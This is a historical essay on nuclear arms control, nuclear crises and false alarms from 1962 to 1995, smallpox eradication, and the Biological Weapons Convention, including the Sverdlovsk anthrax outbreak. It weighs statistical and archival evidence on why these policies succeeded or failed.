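Supporters and sceptics of the treaty agree that most members never tried to build a bomb, and that most of the countries that obtained one after 1970 were non-members. Sceptics argue that governments joined because they had already decided against nuclear weapons. Von Stein made a similar argument about the IMF agreement.

There is good evidence that countries that joined the treaty already differed from those that did not. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar analysed when states joined between 1968 and 2000, in research that Potter considers arguably the most careful of its kind. Countries with few enemies, or with little technical or economic ability to build a bomb, signed relatively quickly, while those with more to lose by giving up the option tended to delay. Simply comparing members with non-members will therefore make the treaty look more effective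 than it is.

Earlier statistical studies disagreed on whether the treaty reduced proliferation. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, a 2016 article by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, reviewed thirteen quantitative studies. According to CSIS, six of them linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were only slightly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and that the treaty offset this effect by helping to spread nuclear technology. Philipp Bleek found no effect on whether states began a weapons programme, but that members that did begin one were less likely to finish.

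Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address self-selection directly. Their unit of analysis was the country-year, for example Egypt in 1975. They first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty by that year, given its characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, and ran a regression on the matched pairs to see whether members pursued or acquired nuclear weapons less often.

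The estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons is 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a nearly sixfold difference. Most countries have never pursued the bomb, so the higher figure can hardly describe an ordinary country. The estimates make most sense for countries with strong reasons to want one.

Hidden motives could produce the same gap. In a hypothetical case, determined governments pursue the bomb in 10% of years and all others never do. If 66% of non-members and 11% of members were determined, the two rates would be 6.6% and 1.1% even if the treaty had no effect. Hidden motives would have to differ this much between countries that Fuhrmann and Lupu had already matched for similarity to explain the whole result. Their own tests also indicated that an omitted factor would need to be quite large to reverse the finding. A smaller one could still have led them to overstate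 the treaty's effect.

CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any such study can prove causation. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use the term "fundamentally unidentified questions" for cases where even plentiful and accurate data could not separate cause from motive. The data on nuclear programmes are neither plentiful nor accurate. So few countries have built a bomb that redating one or two secret programmes can change a study's conclusion.

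Another limitation of matching is that it could understate the treaty's effect, because it compares members with non-members in a world where the treaty exists. If Argentina felt safer because most of its neighbours were under inspection, the treaty influenced Argentina before it joined, and the comparison would miss that benefit. The direction of Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is therefore more believable than its size.

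### Why so many capable countries stopped

The best evidence for doubting the treaty's influence is the timing of national decisions. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, cited by Potter, points out that if the treaty had been decisive, far more countries should have built bombs before it became widely accepted. Etel Solingen compared nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most of those that chose to remain non-nuclear did so before ratifying the treaty. Potter replies that Hymans and Solingen draw on only 13 states between them, too few to rule out a modest effect. But his own work on the former Soviet republics also led him to treat the NPT as a secondary influence.

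Cost and technical difficulty explain why many poor countries never tried to build nuclear weapons, but they explain much less about countries such as Canada, Sweden and Japan, which had the money and the scientists.

Fear of enemies, the traditional explanation for why countries want nuclear weapons, fits the first nuclear powers better than it fits the countries that stopped pursuing them. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, observed that the threats facing countries such as South Korea, Israel and Taiwan had stayed roughly constant for thirty years while some of their nuclear policies changed. Argentina and Brazil, in a much safer region, kept their weapons options open for more than two decades and then gave them up.

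Many analysts credit alliances with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, since a country under American protection has less need for a bomb of its own. Solingen answers that such protection was neither necessary nor sufficient. Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa abandoned their nuclear programmes without it, while superpower commitments failed to persuade Israel, Pakistan, Iraq or North Korea to do the same. Her examples show that alliances cannot be the whole explanation, but alliances may still have made a difference.

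South Korea's government began work towards a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country. It ratified the NPT in 1975 under American pressure, but went ahead with plans to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance, and South Korea cancelled it in early 1976. Ratification had evidently not ended the government's interest in a bomb. American leverage had more effect, partly because South Korea still needed a foreign supplier.

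Nicholas Miller generalises this argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). American laws of the late 1970s credibly threatened to cut off aid to countries seeking the bomb. Governments that depended on the United States therefore avoided weapons programmes, and those that went ahead had the least to lose. Sanctions usually failed against these governments, so a simple count of successes and failures understates the effect of sanctions. Miller's account fits the pattern after 1980 well, but such deterrence leaves little evidence and cannot explain restraint before the laws existed.

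In a related argument, Miller contends in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a civilian nuclear industry gives a country skills useful for building weapons, but also attracts attention and gives foreign suppliers something to withhold. If he is right, Atoms for Peace was less reckless than its critics feared.

India's 1974 nuclear test pushed exporters to tighten their rules. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries published a "trigger list" of equipment they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate voluntary limits on sensitive sales. These controls made secret programmes slower and more expensive, though they could be evaded. Pakistan obtained designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from a plant in the Netherlands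 where a Pakistani engineer had worked.

Solingen's own explanation is domestic politics. Leaders who stay in power through trade, foreign investment and economic growth avoid nuclear weapons because building them would put all three at risk. Nationalist or radical religious coalitions that reject the world economy have less to lose. Potter found that this fitted Ukraine's decision to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory, but not the same decision by Belarus, whose leader, a nuclear physicist, thought such weapons immoral and useless. The theory also depends on how other countries behave, because a trading nation suffers for building a bomb only if its partners punish it. The forces that Solingen and Miller describe therefore probably worked together.

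The case for moral and social norms is harder to test. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of states engaged in nuclear weapons work declined after 1960, which they attribute partly to the Irish resolution and then to the NPT. They argue that countries which became independent after 1961 came to see being non-nuclear as part of good citizenship. But many of those new states could not have built a bomb anyway, so adding them to the total automatically lowers the share. Maria Rost Rublee, who studied Japan and Egypt, describes a more specific process in which the treaty created offices, budgets and officials with an interest in compliance. According to Potter, most of the 13 case studies in a later research project found little sign that norms alone had determined states' nuclear decisions.

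Pressure from a powerful ally has the best-documented effect on individual decisions about nuclear weapons, and inspections made it easier to know when to apply that pressure. But it depended on the ally's other priorities. In 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 Congress allowed the aid to resume. Pakistan was able to build a bomb before the end of the decade.

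## 1962–1995: nuclear crises and false alarms, and what was learned from them

Inspectors could slow the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, but had no influence over how the United States and the Soviet Union handled the thousands they already had. A leader's decision or a mistake could have started a war between the two. Researchers have reconstructed several near misses from declassified documents and participants' memories. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe thirteen between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House. They warn that the list may be incomplete because governments keep such events secret.

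### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He put the chance of war at "between one in three and even" (Stigler 2016, *The Danger of False Peril*). On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

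Both leaders wanted a settlement by then, but neither controlled everything his own forces were doing. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights hid the stars its pilot was steering by. Soviet fighters chased it. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles because forces in Alaska were on alert, and only the pilots' discipline prevented their use. Khrushchev later asked Kennedy whether Soviet forces might not have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber.

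The most famous episode of that day involved B-59, one of four Soviet submarines sent towards Cuba with nuclear torpedoes. American ships were dropping small practice charges to make it surface. According to Lewis and colleagues, Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but nobody had passed this on to the submarines.

Accounts of what followed disagree. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes the account of Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept team on board. In Orlov's version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that they would blast the Americans even if they died doing it. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

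According to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on and fired past it. Savitsky thought the war had started, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

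Neither version rests on a full eyewitness account. Orlov was not on the tower, and Ryurik Ketov, who described the blocked stairway in 2012, had commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov was there, but in his only known public talk on the subject, in 1997, he avoided the nuclear question and his own part. The sources also differ on whether each boat carried one nuclear torpedo or three. Savitsky probably came close to using one, and Arkhipov probably helped to stop him. No one knows whether the destruction of an American warship would have led to general nuclear war.

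For a long time many analysts thought Kennedy and Khrushchev had managed the Cuban missile crisis well. More recent work gives more weight to events that neither man ordered. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, treats organisational malfunction as a potential cause of war in its own right, because so many layers of both militaries could act.

### The hotline, the test ban and the first limits

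During the crisis, messages between the two leaders took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct hotline. They chose a teleprinter line because written messages left less room for misunderstanding than telephone calls. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Lewis and colleagues think the hotline's popular image gives false comfort. A faster message helps only if the other side believes it and somebody passes it on to the people with the weapons.

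In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They were motivated by fear of both war and fallout. The governance lag was nine years, measured from the 1954 test at Bikini. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty allowed underground tests because Washington wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would accept.

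The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is one of the clearer cases of a rule changing behaviour. The United States and the Soviet Union had tested at a record rate in 1962, so they had not lost interest in testing, but they moved their tests underground once the treaty applied. Fallout dropped sharply. The arms race continued, however, and both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit the weapons themselves in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Negotiators feared that larger defences would push the other side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and each side promised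 not to interfere with the other's satellites. Verification by satellite avoided the quarrel over foreign inspectors that had helped defeat the plans of 1946.

Satellite images could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement did not limit that number. Both countries put several warheads on a single missile, so their arsenals grew during the freeze. Significant reductions came only with later treaties.

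Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, so the move to safer launch controls had begun before it. These locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher command. They spread slowly, and American missile submarines did not have them until the 1990s. They protect only against unauthorised use, so they would not stop a launch ordered by a president who believed a false warning, because the codes would be sent with the order.

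### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

By the 1970s, American satellites could detect missile launches 25 to 30 minutes before impact. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, combined the satellite and radar reports and sent warnings to other commands. After assessment and consultation, the president might have three to seven minutes left to decide whether to retaliate.

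On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a Soviet missile attack. Documents that the National Security Archive later published put the number of missiles at 1,400. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that technicians were testing software that simulated an attack, and that the simulation moved into the live warning display for reasons nobody could reproduce. This corrects the account Pentagon officials gave reporters, that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The false attack appeared simultaneously at the bomber command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

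Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, the same computers failed in a different way. NORAD constantly sent messages showing "000" missiles launched. A faulty chip worth 46 cents changed some of the zeros to twos, so the messages showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the system again to find the fault, and it produced a second false warning and alert.

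In each case, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. The alerts went no further because the sensors were separate from the computers that had failed.

Sources disagree about when Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was woken at about three in the morning and told that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute away from telephoning President Jimmy Carter when a final call cancelled the alarm. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places this in November 1979, while Lewis and colleagues and Kimball (2019) place it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the false alarm that month came from a chip that turned zeros into twos, which would explain the figure of 2,200.

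NORAD changed its rules on the evidence needed to support a launch, and the Air Force built a separate centre so that nobody would have to run simulated attacks on the live computers. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Pentagon officials drafted a reply that called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting. He also wrote that such alerts were not rare and that official complacency about them disturbed him.

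### The Soviet alarm of September 1983 and Able Archer

The best-known Soviet false alarm came at a much worse time, in September 1983. Soviet leaders feared the new American missiles due to arrive in Europe that autumn, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a satellite warning centre near Moscow reported that five American missiles were on their way.

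Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to report an attack to his superiors at once, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to respond. He told them it was a false alarm. He had been taught to expect a first strike with far more than five missiles, and the system could not pick up the missiles' trails. It took another 15 to 20 minutes to confirm that he was right, longer than the leaders would have had to decide. The satellite had probably registered reflected sunlight as rocket exhaust. Soviet engineers later added a check against a satellite in a different orbit.

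Most of this story comes from interviews Petrov gave many years later. He had no authority to launch anything, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion. But Petrov relied on a hunch in place of a second, independent sensor, which American officers had not needed to do in 1979.

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year's exercise was more realistic than usual, with new release procedures and dummy warheads. Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack, and Soviet doctrine held that an exercise was good cover for one. The Soviet air force in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and the KGB wrongly told its stations abroad that American bases were on alert too.

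Historians disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, used newly released American documents to argue that top Soviet leaders believed the attack was real. According to one document, a Soviet air commander had ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. But the available records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, do not mention the exercise. General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff at the time, said that nobody there expected an immediate strike. Fraise and colleagues (2023), in *Able Archer*, conclude that nobody can yet determine how close a call it was. The documents are better evidence of a real alert among Soviet forces in the field than of a decision in Moscow to strike first.

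American commanders noticed the unusual activity and decided not to raise their own alert, which probably mattered more than anything else that week. The White House had already dropped a plan for President Ronald Reagan to take part because it worried about how this would look in Moscow. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he gradually realised many Soviet officials genuinely feared an American first strike. The superpowers agreed in 1987 to set up centres for exchanging warnings, and in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles.

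### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Those notifications covered only American and Soviet missiles. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It was larger than their earlier ones, and on Russian radar it looked like an American missile fired from a submarine. Within minutes the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike was in front of President Boris Yeltsin. He talked with his chief of staff for several minutes, until the radar showed the rocket would land outside Russia.

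Norway had written to its neighbours about the launch five weeks beforehand, but the letter probably never reached the radar crews. Similarly, in 1962 word of the practice charges had reached Moscow but not the submarine crews. Lewis and colleagues point out that the Russian warning system worked properly but misidentified the launch. Relations with the West were good, which must have made an attack hard to believe. A later Chatham House study cites the incident as evidence that countries should share information even when relations are friendly. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint warning centre in Moscow, but they never opened it.

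### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for failures like these in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff. Backup devices may not help, since they add complexity. He also saw no good way to organise the staff, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control.

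Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley drew a more hopeful lesson from aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run great risks every day but have few disasters. In work that became known as high-reliability theory, they attributed this record to overlapping backups, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and junior staff who had the authority to act when they saw a problem.

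Much of the disagreement depends on whether backups fail independently. Suppose two warning systems each show a false attack for one minute in a million. If their faults are unrelated, both will show a false attack at the same time for one minute in a trillion. If one fault in a hundred affects both systems, that will happen for about one minute in a hundred million, or ten thousand times as often.

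Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose it as a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and an apparently excellent safety record. In the archives he found many more close calls than officials had acknowledged. On 25 October 1962, for example, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at what was probably a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots who believed war had begun headed for the runway in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving a car into their path.

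Sagan also found backups that created new dangers. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It was there to watch the radar, so that commanders who lost contact with the base could tell whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. If the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar, the bomber and the cable at once, just as in a real attack. The Air Force ended its routine flights of nuclear-armed bombers after the crash.

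Sagan's findings on learning are the most damaging to the hopeful view. On 28 October 1962 radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. The operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. In November 1979 a simulated attack again appeared as a real one. Sagan argued that officials tend to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual, because admitting a fault in the design would hurt their organisation. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter on the 1979 incident, fits his description. It said the system had "properly and automatically" sent the warning to the other command centres.

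Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow's theory better than its rival, although no accident with an American weapon had caused a nuclear explosion and no false alarm had led to war. High-reliability theorists can fairly answer that safeguards stopped every one of these incidents from going that far. La Porte also objected that his group had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability, without promising that any could guarantee it. It is also hard to say what would count against Perrow's theory if both accidents and near misses count in its favour. Sagan's evidence on backups and learning is more useful, because the two theories made different predictions about both and he could check which was right.

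### Luck or control?

Lewis and colleagues say nuclear war was avoided partly through luck and partly because individuals disobeyed instructions. Benoît Pelopidas, one of those colleagues, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous because people who think a crisis is manageable will take more risks in it.

The French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded instead that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were prudent, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant" from nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly thinks the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

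They disagree partly over what to call good judgement. If most officers in their place would have acted as Arkhipov and Petrov did, the two cases are examples of control; otherwise they are examples of luck. Tertrais has the better case on the American false alarms, because different officers on different nights checked the sensors and stood down, as their training required. B-59 looks much more like luck. Arkhipov was chief of staff for four submarines and could have sailed on any of them, and no procedure required a signalling officer to be in the captain's way.

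The harmless endings of the thirteen incidents in the Chatham House study do not establish how risky they were. If each had carried a 1% chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them without it would have been 88%. At 5% each, it would still have been 51%. The incidents are also not a random sample, because researchers know most about those that governments chose to disclose or that witnesses survived to describe, and they tend to write about the alarming ones. The political scientist Andrew Bennett compiled a different list, with twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation.

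### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

Survival itself is also evidence, and the survival formula shows how much it is worth.

| Constant annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of eighty years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

A 1945 estimate that the risk of nuclear war was 10% a year was almost certainly too high. But the record since then is only weak evidence for an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1%. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long would be about 92% at the lower risk and 45% at the higher, a ratio of about two to one. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now be about 67% confident in the lower one. Someone who began 90% sure of the higher figure should still be about 81% sure of it. The evidence would favour the lower figure by twenty to one only after some 330 years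 without a nuclear war, counted from 1945.

These calculations assume the same risk every year, but the risk clearly varied. Suppose Kennedy's lower estimate was right and 1962 carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, while every other year carried 0.1%. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for all eighty years would then be about 62%, the same as with a constant annual risk of 0.6%. In that case, future risk would depend almost entirely on how often such crises recur. Kennedy's figure was also only an impression, and he was speaking of war with the Soviet Union, which might have stayed conventional.

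Engineers estimate the risk of rare disasters by breaking them into steps that happen often enough to measure. Martin Hellman, who has applied the method to nuclear deterrence, explains that it is harder to use there than in a power station because a crisis can be more or less severe, while a cooling pump either works or fails. Even a crude version is informative, though. If a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years and one in a hundred leads to a launch, the annual risk from false alarms is 0.1%. If one in ten does, the risk is 1%. The frequency of serious false alarms can be estimated from the archives. The chance that one leads to a launch depends on what a leader would do on receiving it in the middle of a crisis, but the alarms that reached the highest levels in 1979, 1980 and 1995 all came outside any confrontation.

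## 1967–2001: smallpox eradicated, biological weapons banned without inspections

While the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for nuclear war, they worked together to eradicate smallpox. In 1967 the disease still killed about two million people a year. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* calls its eradication arguably the most successful case of superpower collaboration in the Cold War.

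In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox to the World Health Organization (WHO). He argued mainly that eradication would be cheaper than vaccinating indefinitely. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year, and every country free of smallpox had to keep vaccinating. The WHO adopted the goal in 1959 but gave it little money or staff, because an American-backed campaign against malaria took priority.

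By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was failing, and the Vietnam War was hurting America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson promised support for smallpox eradication in 1965. In 1967 the WHO began a properly funded programme under the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson. The United States supplied much of the money and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine.

### How the campaign worked

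The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every country, which had worked in Europe and North America. But in India and in West and Central Africa, according to *Smallpox* (Breman, 2021), health workers had given more vaccinations than there were people, and the epidemics continued. Much of the vaccine was ineffective. The WHO concluded that no more than 10% of the vaccine in use in affected countries in 1967 met its standards. Freeze-dried vaccine, which survived tropical heat, solved part of the problem. A new two-pronged needle also helped, because it used only a quarter as much vaccine and health workers needed little training to use it (Healio, 2013).

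The campaign also changed its strategy. William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, showed that vaccinating around each outbreak worked far better than vaccinating everyone. Parts of the idea were old. The English town of Leicester had relied on prompt reporting, isolation and quarantine since 1877, according to Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*. In its developed form, known as surveillance and ring vaccination, the method worked like this:

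1. Searchers went from village to village and followed up rumours of people with a rash.
2. They isolated each patient at or near home, supplied food, and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs had fallen off.
3. They vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, then the neighbours and the people of villages within 5 km.
4. They checked the vaccinations against maps and a census of each village, so that they missed nobody.
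5. They sent word to the places where the patient had probably caught the disease and to those he or she had visited since, and searches began there too.

In the Indian subcontinent, as many as 150,000 workers searched for cases at one time and found far more than routine reports had shown. The slogan "Smallpox Target Zero" shifted attention away from the number of vaccinations performed, according to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*. This mattered because officials who counted vaccinations could report success during an epidemic.

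Somalia recorded the last natural case of smallpox in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign cost about $23 million a year, according to the Center for Global Development.

This campaign is easier to judge than a nuclear treaty because anyone could count the cases, and smallpox disappeared within a few years of the searchers' arrival in places where it had persisted for centuries. Smallpox was also an unusually good target because it infected only humans, nobody carried it without symptoms, and ordinary people could recognise the rash. Most importantly, no government gained anything from having smallpox among its own people, so none had a reason to cheat.

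The last death from smallpox was caused by virus from a laboratory. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied smallpox. She fell ill with the disease in August 1978 and died on 11 September. Her mother caught it and survived, and Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, killed himself. An official inquiry traced the virus to the laboratory and suggested that it had travelled through an air duct, but a court later cleared the university, and nobody has established the route. The laboratory had been due to give up its smallpox work at the end of that year. Other laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by the mid-1980s only two, one American and one Soviet, officially held the virus.

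### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its work to defence, such as vaccines. He said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969) that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He also said that his administration's review of the subject was the first thorough one at presidential level, and that the subject had been considered taboo under Eisenhower.

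There were less noble reasons too. Germ weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, so commanders had little use for them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with them. Biological weapons were also cheap compared with nuclear ones, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had an interest in discouraging others from developing them. Public anger also helped, after thousands of sheep died in 1968 near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas.

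The United States gave up its biological weapons without waiting for a treaty or a promise from another country, and it had destroyed its stocks by 1973. In the 1946 talks on nuclear weapons, Baruch and Gromyko had each refused to go first. Nixon was able to go first because his own officials thought the country could do without biological weapons. However, a Senate committee discovered in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small store of toxins against the president's orders.

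### What the convention bans and what it lacks

Britain had already drafted a treaty, and Nixon supported it. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for peaceful or protective purposes. They must destroy any weapons they have and must not help anyone else make them. The ban covers any organism, including ones nobody had thought of in 1972, because it depends on what the organism is for. But this means the same vat of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's purpose, a problem the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants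 had seen in atomic plants.

The BWC created no inspectorate to judge whether a member's work was peaceful. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Three of the permanent members, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, were the treaty's official custodians. The British draft had proposed that the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but negotiators dropped the idea.

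Nobody used the complaint procedure for 47 years. In 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, Russia used it to accuse the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), Ukraine and the United States answered that the laboratories did public health work that they had documented openly for years. The council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

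The governance lag was about thirty years, counted from 1945, when American officials began to learn what the Japanese army had done with germ weapons in China. For China and France, which did not join the ban until 1984, it was 39 years. The Soviet Union's lag was longer than the dates suggest because it violated the ban after signing it.

### The Soviet programme

Soon after signing the ban, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons work. In 1973 it began to build Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories eventually employed some 60,000 people. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later took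 the name Ken Alibek, said that the Soviet programme had also prepared smallpox for use as a weapon. If so, the Soviet Union saw a military opportunity in the end of smallpox vaccination, even though it had proposed eradicating the disease and given most of the vaccine.

Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. Neither country could check on the other. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured abandoned American weapons sites during an exchange of visits.

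In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. That October an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported an accident, and it later estimated that about a thousand people had died. American analysts re-examined their satellite pictures and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

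The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the evidence for the CIA and was not convinced there had been an accident. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. After Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States in 1988, Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He kept asking to visit the city, and in 1992 the new Russian government let him in.

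The secret police had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. They compared a list of 68 dead, which the government had drawn up to compensate families, with grave markers and with notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives, friends and survivors to find out where each patient had been in early April.

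The team then mapped where the patients had probably been during the day. Of the 66 whose home and workplace they knew, 57 had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three more lived inside it. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 km away.

Five of the patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever again that month. Infected meat could not explain this pattern. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April and drifted south.

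They counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors, after removing three names from the official list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and adding one unidentified man. The figure is a minimum, since some deaths may be missing from every list, but it is much closer to the 64 that Soviet doctors admitted in 1988 than to the early rumours. The Soviet account was wrong about the cause, which American analysts had identified correctly, although some of them thought contaminated meat must have caused the later deaths. But the interviews and records showed that inhaled anthrax could take up to 43 days to make someone ill or kill them.

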